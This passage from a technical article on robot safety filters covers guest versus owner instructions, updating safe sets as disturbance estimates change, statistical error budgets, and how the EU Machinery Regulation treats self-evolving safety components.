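A filter that accepts instructions can also receive wrong ones. Tabbara and colleagues tested this by asking for coloured cubes when the scene contained only cylinders in those colours. The robot still grasped the intended objects in the right order in 64 per cent of runs, compared with 72 per cent when the instruction named the correct shape. Choosing the closest match helped here, but with a misheard restriction it could protect the wrong object. The researchers note that whether a filter should refuse or choose the closest match depends on what the user meant. Showing the user the new region on a map before the robot relies on it could expose some misunderstandings.

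An instruction can also be clear but come from someone with no right to give it. Tsai and colleagues point out that a homeowner's restriction, a guest's request and a warning label may all reach a robot as language. Current vision-language-action models do not generally distinguish between the levels of authority of these sources, and putting a safety rule at the start of the prompt does not solve this.

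One proposal is to give the robot separate inputs for its task and its safety requirements, with a check outside the model on who may change the requirements. If a homeowner has closed a room and a guest asks the robot to fetch something from it, the robot should treat the request as a task, not as permission to enter. Similarly, a warning label could alert the robot to a hazard without changing its safety requirements. Permission to enter one room should not weaken any other restriction.

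A simple policy would let anyone add a restriction but only the owner remove one. That would stop a guest from opening the closed room, but the guest could still immobilise the robot by declaring every room forbidden, which could be dangerous if it was bringing someone medicine. The owner's authority also needs limits, because an authorised command can still physically endanger other people. Tsai and colleagues present their scheme as a research proposal and have not tested it on a robot. Santos and colleagues ran their system on a robot, but it does not check who is speaking.

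## Keeping a guarantee valid when it is updated

When an owner adds a restriction or the robot revises its estimate of the floor, the filter has to replace its safe set, often while the robot is moving. The robot may then be in a state that the old set allowed but the new one excludes. The new set also depends on an estimate that may be wrong, and every further update adds another chance of error.

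### When the robot is outside the new set

Suppose the delivery robot has learned that the disturbance bound D is 0.3 and is driving at 2 m/s, 0.60 metres from the wall. It needs 0.54 metres to stop, so V is +0.06. New measurements then raise D to 1.5. The robot now needs 0.80 metres, and V drops to −0.20. If the disturbance is 1.5, the robot hits the wall at 1.0 m/s even with full braking. If the new bound is too cautious and the disturbance is still 0.3, the robot stops 6 centimetres from the wall.

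A policy that has learned to deliver quickly will often be in this position, because it brakes as late as the filter allows. On every approach at 2 m/s, the robot passes the 0.80-metre mark, starts braking at 0.54 metres and stays outside the more cautious set for about 0.67 seconds, until it has almost stopped.

Only updates that shrink the true safe set cause the swap problem. Tonkens and colleagues suggest that if a robot is outside the new set, its policy's goal should change to the nearest state inside it. Another option is to tighten the barrier constraint by the rate at which the update is lowering h, but the actuators may not be able to satisfy the tighter constraint. Neither measure would help the delivery robot at 0.60 metres, which is already braking as hard as it can. The safety proof of AL-Sunni and colleagues assumes that part of the problem does not occur.

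### Ways to avoid the swap problem

The simplest solution is to let the safe set grow but never shrink. A robot inside the old set is then also inside every later one. Methods that only narrow the range of possible parameters work this way. But if new data show that the set includes unsafe states, the robot cannot remove them. Under this rule, Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor would have kept its second safe set, which was too permissive.

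Engineers can also keep the original, cautious set as a fallback. The robot may leave it only for states from which it can return within a fixed time. Suppose the fallback is the set for D = 1.5. If the robot brakes from 2 m/s at 0.60 metres and the disturbance is 0.3, it is back inside the fallback set after 0.28 seconds, when it has slowed to 0.96 m/s. From then on, it can stay safe even if the disturbance rises to 1.5.

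If the designers allow only 0.1 seconds for the return, the robot must start braking at 0.71 metres, which is between the 0.80 metres of the fallback set and the 0.54 metres of the larger one. The robot then stays safe as long as it gets 0.1 seconds' warning before the disturbance rises. But the fallback set also assumes a limit on the disturbance, so it gives no protection on the mopped floor, where the disturbance of 3 exceeds that limit.

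If measurements show that the robot's current bound is too low, the filter should intervene before the new set is ready, as the confidence tests of Fisac and colleagues do. Suppose the measurements first point to a disturbance of 1.5 when the robot is 0.80 metres from the wall. If it brakes immediately, it just stops in time. If it brakes a tenth of a second later, it is already at 0.60 metres and can no longer avoid the collision. Recomputing the set took about 2 seconds in the quadrotor experiment, which is far too long to wait.

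The delivery robot can combine these measures by braking at the first sign of doubt and loading the new set once it has stopped. While it stands still, clear of the wall, it is safe from any disturbance its brakes can overcome. A drone has no such state in the air, because whether it can hover safely depends on the wind.

### From one state to every state

Even if the swap goes well, the new set can be wrong because its disturbance bound is an estimate. A 95 per cent interval at each state does not cover all states at once. For 100 states with independent errors, the chance that every interval is right is only

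0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6 per cent. Correlation between the errors makes the real figure higher.

Even without knowing the correlations, engineers can limit the chance that at least one interval is wrong, because it is never more than the sum of the individual chances. To be 95 per cent sure of 100 intervals together, they can allow each one a 0.05 per cent chance of being wrong. Each interval then has to extend 3.48 standard deviations either side of the mean, instead of the 1.96 needed for a single interval at 95 per cent.

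Suppose the delivery robot's estimate of the disturbance has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation σ of 0.2 everywhere. The wider intervals raise the bound from 0.69 to 1.00, which increases the stopping distance from 2 m/s from 0.60 to 0.67 metres. That increase is modest, but Fisac and colleagues warn that demanding very high confidence can leave a small safe set or none at all.

### Error budgets for repeated updates

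The same arithmetic applies to repeated updates. If each of 100 updates had an independent 5 per cent chance of producing a wrong bound, the chance that all 100 bounds were right would again be 0.6 per cent. Real updates share most of their data, so their errors are not independent, but each new batch of data can introduce another error.

A robot that may run for years cannot divide its allowed error equally, because nobody knows how many updates there will be. It can give each update a smaller budget than the last. If δ is the total error allowed, the budget for update k can be

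δ_k = 6δ / (π²k²)

The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, so these budgets add up to at most δ, however long the robot runs. The chance that at least one bound is ever wrong is then at most δ.

The table shows the effect for δ = 5 per cent, with each budget divided among 100 states. The last column gives the result if the estimate never improves.

| Update | Error allowed | Interval, in standard deviations | Stopping distance from 2 m/s |
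|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 33 | ± 3.61 | 0.67 m |
| 10 | 1 in 3,290 | ± 4.67 | 0.72 m |
| 100 | 1 in 329,000 | ± 5.54 | 0.77 m |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3.3 billion | ± 6.98 | 0.87 m |

By the last row, the filter is more cautious than with the original fixed bound of 1.5, which required 0.80 metres. Updates help only if new data reduce σ faster than the intervals widen. For example, if σ has fallen to 0.05 by the hundredth update, the stopping distance is 0.58 metres. It therefore makes sense to update rarely, such as each time the amount of data has doubled, which would mean only about 20 updates in the robot's first million measurements.

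Any other budgets that add up to δ would also work, but some waste more of it. Halving the budget at each update would allow an error probability of only 1 in 21 million at update 20, compared with 1 in 13,000 under the formula above.

### Data that depend on the policy

Adding up the error budgets works even if the updates are not independent, but each interval must be valid on its own. Textbook intervals usually assume that someone decided in advance where and how often to measure. A learning robot violates this assumption because its earlier measurements shape its policy, which determines where it measures next.

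Suppose the true disturbance in one aisle of a warehouse is 1.0, and each measurement is 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low with equal probability. If the first reading is 1.5, the policy keeps the robot out of the aisle, so the estimate stays at 1.5. If the first reading is 0.5, the robot returns and measures once more, and the average of its two readings is either 0.5 or 1.0. Over many robots, the final estimates average 1.125, even though the sensor has no bias.

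That error is cautious, but the timing of updates can cause dangerous ones. Suppose the software recalculates an ordinary 95 per cent interval after every measurement and enlarges the safe set as soon as the interval allows it. The software is then more likely to enlarge the set when noise makes the floor look better than it is. If the robot keeps measuring long enough, such an interval is certain to exclude the true value at some point.

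In their tutorial, Schoellig and colleagues state that the usual uncertainty bounds for Gaussian processes assume a Gaussian prior and independent, identically distributed measurement noise. Neither assumption concerns how the robot chose the states. But the tutorial deals mainly with offline learning, where engineers collect the data before the controller runs, so a robot that keeps learning needs bounds that stay valid when the data are checked repeatedly.

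### Bounds that hold at all times

If the disturbance is a random draw from the assumed Gaussian process, the changing policy does not distort the model's mean and σ. The policy chooses each new state using only data the model already has, so the choice adds no information about the disturbance. The mean and σ are therefore the same as if engineers had picked those states in advance.

The chance that a normally distributed error exceeds c standard deviations is at most e^(−c²/2). With m grid states and the budgets δ_k, this gives

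|d(x) − mean_k(x)| ≤ c_k σ_k(x), where c_k = √(2 ln(m/δ_k))

With a probability of at least 1 − δ, this holds at all m states after every update. For 100 states and δ = 5 per cent, c₁ is 4.0, slightly more than the exact 3.61 in the table. For 10,000 states it is 5.0, so c₁ grows slowly as the grid gets finer. To cover the states between grid points, engineers also need a limit on how steeply the disturbance can change, which Fisac and colleagues already assume.

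A real floor is not a random draw, however. A second kind of bound treats d as a fixed but unknown function. It comes from the theory of bandit problems, in which a learner also chooses its own samples:

|d(x) − mean(x)| ≤ [ B + √( 2 ln(1/δ) + ln det(I + K/σ_n²) ) ] σ(x)

K and σ_n are defined as before. B limits how large and irregular the function can be, measured relative to the kernel. With probability at least 1 − δ, the inequality holds at every state and after every measurement, whatever rule the robot uses to choose the next state from past data, so it needs neither a grid nor a series of budgets.

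In the earlier example of a single measurement, with σ_f = 1 and σ_n = 0.1, the ordinary 95 per cent interval at the measured state was ±0.20. With B = 2, the stronger bound gives ±0.52. After 100 measurements at the same state, the stronger bound narrows to ±0.06, because σ falls much faster than the term in brackets grows.

Engineers still have to choose B and the kernel in advance. In this example, choosing B = 2 means assuming that no disturbance exceeds 2 m/s², so the bound does not apply to the mopped floor. Fisac and colleagues refitted the kernel's settings to each batch of data, and neither bound accounts for this refitting. With only 10 seconds of flight data, such a fit can easily make the disturbance look smoother or smaller than it is.

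Both bounds also assume that the disturbance function never changes. For slowly changing conditions, Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as another input to the Gaussian process, so that old measurements count for less. The intervals then widen again as the data age, so the safe set can shrink even while the robot is collecting no data, and the swap problem can arise without any unfavorable measurements.

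### The case for leaving the guarantee fixed

These difficulties are all reasons not to update the guarantee. Engineers can test a fixed safe set thoroughly before sale, an outside auditor can examine the same set, and investigators can reproduce its behaviour after an accident. If a thousand robots each compute a new set every day, they produce 365,000 sets a year, and nobody will inspect most of them.

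Updating a set also allows bad data to corrupt it, which cannot happen to a fixed set. Suppose the real disturbance is 1.5, so full braking slows the robot at 2.5 m/s², but a faulty sensor reads 10 per cent too high, at 2.75. The software then calculates D as 1.25 and shortens the stopping distance from 0.80 to 0.73 metres, and the robot hits the wall at 0.6 m/s. More data from the same sensor would tighten the estimate around the wrong value, because the bounds above allow for random noise but not for a constant error. Someone could also cause this error deliberately by tampering with the sensor.

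### What European machinery law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. It covers machines such as warehouse robots but excludes ordinary cars and machines built for temporary use in research laboratories.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories of product that a third party must assess. Two of these are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machinery with such systems built in. Both categories concern the part of the machine that ensures safety. A filter that learns from data during operation probably belongs to one of them, but a policy that learns behind a filter computed from equations does not obviously belong to either. Manufacturers therefore have a practical reason to keep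 the filter fixed.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a product-testing company, argues that the term also covers models that stop learning before deployment, because their unpredictability comes from training. On that reading, freezing a neural safety critic would not avoid third-party assessment. Intertek has a commercial interest in a broad definition, and its view is not official.

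The law still allows machines to learn. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in a risk assessment that covers foreseeable hazards from the ways the machine is meant to change. The control system must prevent changes to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes the machine makes while learning.

An update procedure with fixed limits seems to fit these rules more easily than an open-ended one. If the software can lower D from 1.5 to no less than 1.0, an assessor can check in advance whether a stopping distance of 0.67 metres is acceptable at 2 m/s. It is less clear whether a statistical method with a 5 per cent chance of ever being wrong satisfies a ban on changes that "could" cause a hazard.

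The regulation also requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption. Self-evolving machines must be correctable at all times. Their software-based safety systems must record data on safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must ensure these data remain available for a year. Logs of safety software versions must remain available for five years after each upload.

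Some of the rules are still unsettled. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence. EUROGIP, a French organisation for occupational risks, states in its notice *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the change took effect on 27 July 2026 and made the Machinery Regulation the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. According to a memorandum published by the Northern Ireland Assembly, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will not apply to these machines directly, but through later amendments to the Machinery Regulation.

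The European Commission has until August 2028 to make those amendments. Ståhl and Romani (2026) object to this on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, arguing that until then machinery makers have no binding equivalent of the AI Act's rules on matters such as data governance. Those rules would be especially relevant to a filter that updates itself from its own measurements.

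Ståhl and Romani imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person and leaves no record that would explain the failure. The Machinery Regulation's recording rule would help if the system counted as self-evolving. But the records are only for demonstrating the manufacturer's compliance to a national authority, so the rule gives neither the driver nor a safety representative the right to see them.

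### A certified guarantee can be false

A fixed guarantee can go out of date even if it has been certified. Suppose the delivery robot's brakes wear until they provide only 3.2 m/s², but the certified set was computed for 4 m/s². With D = 1.5, the robot now needs 1.18 metres to stop from 2 m/s. The filter still starts braking 0.80 metres from the wall, so the robot hits it at 1.1 m/s, even though it was properly certified. Tests before sale could not have revealed this unless they included worn brakes. The unchecked quadrotor in the fan test crashed for a similar reason.

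Under the Machinery Regulation, protective measures should aim to eliminate risk throughout a machine's foreseeable lifetime, so a set that is correct only on the day of sale is not enough. The law does not treat every later change as a new design, because "substantial modification" covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. An assessor could therefore examine a planned update procedure, including its limits and its response to faulty sensors, without having to approve each new set.

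The most cautious procedure would let the robot tighten the certified filter but never loosen it. With the worn brakes and a top speed of 2 m/s, the filter would only need to act when V falls to 0.38 metres instead of zero. The robot would then brake at 1.18 metres, using the same certified table.

Shrinking the safe set goes against the rule that only lets it grow, so the swap problem returns. The software has to detect the wear while the robot still has room to stop. Faulty data can also make the filter tighten when it should not. The delivery robot would then only slow down or stop in a corridor, but a drone over water might have nowhere to land.
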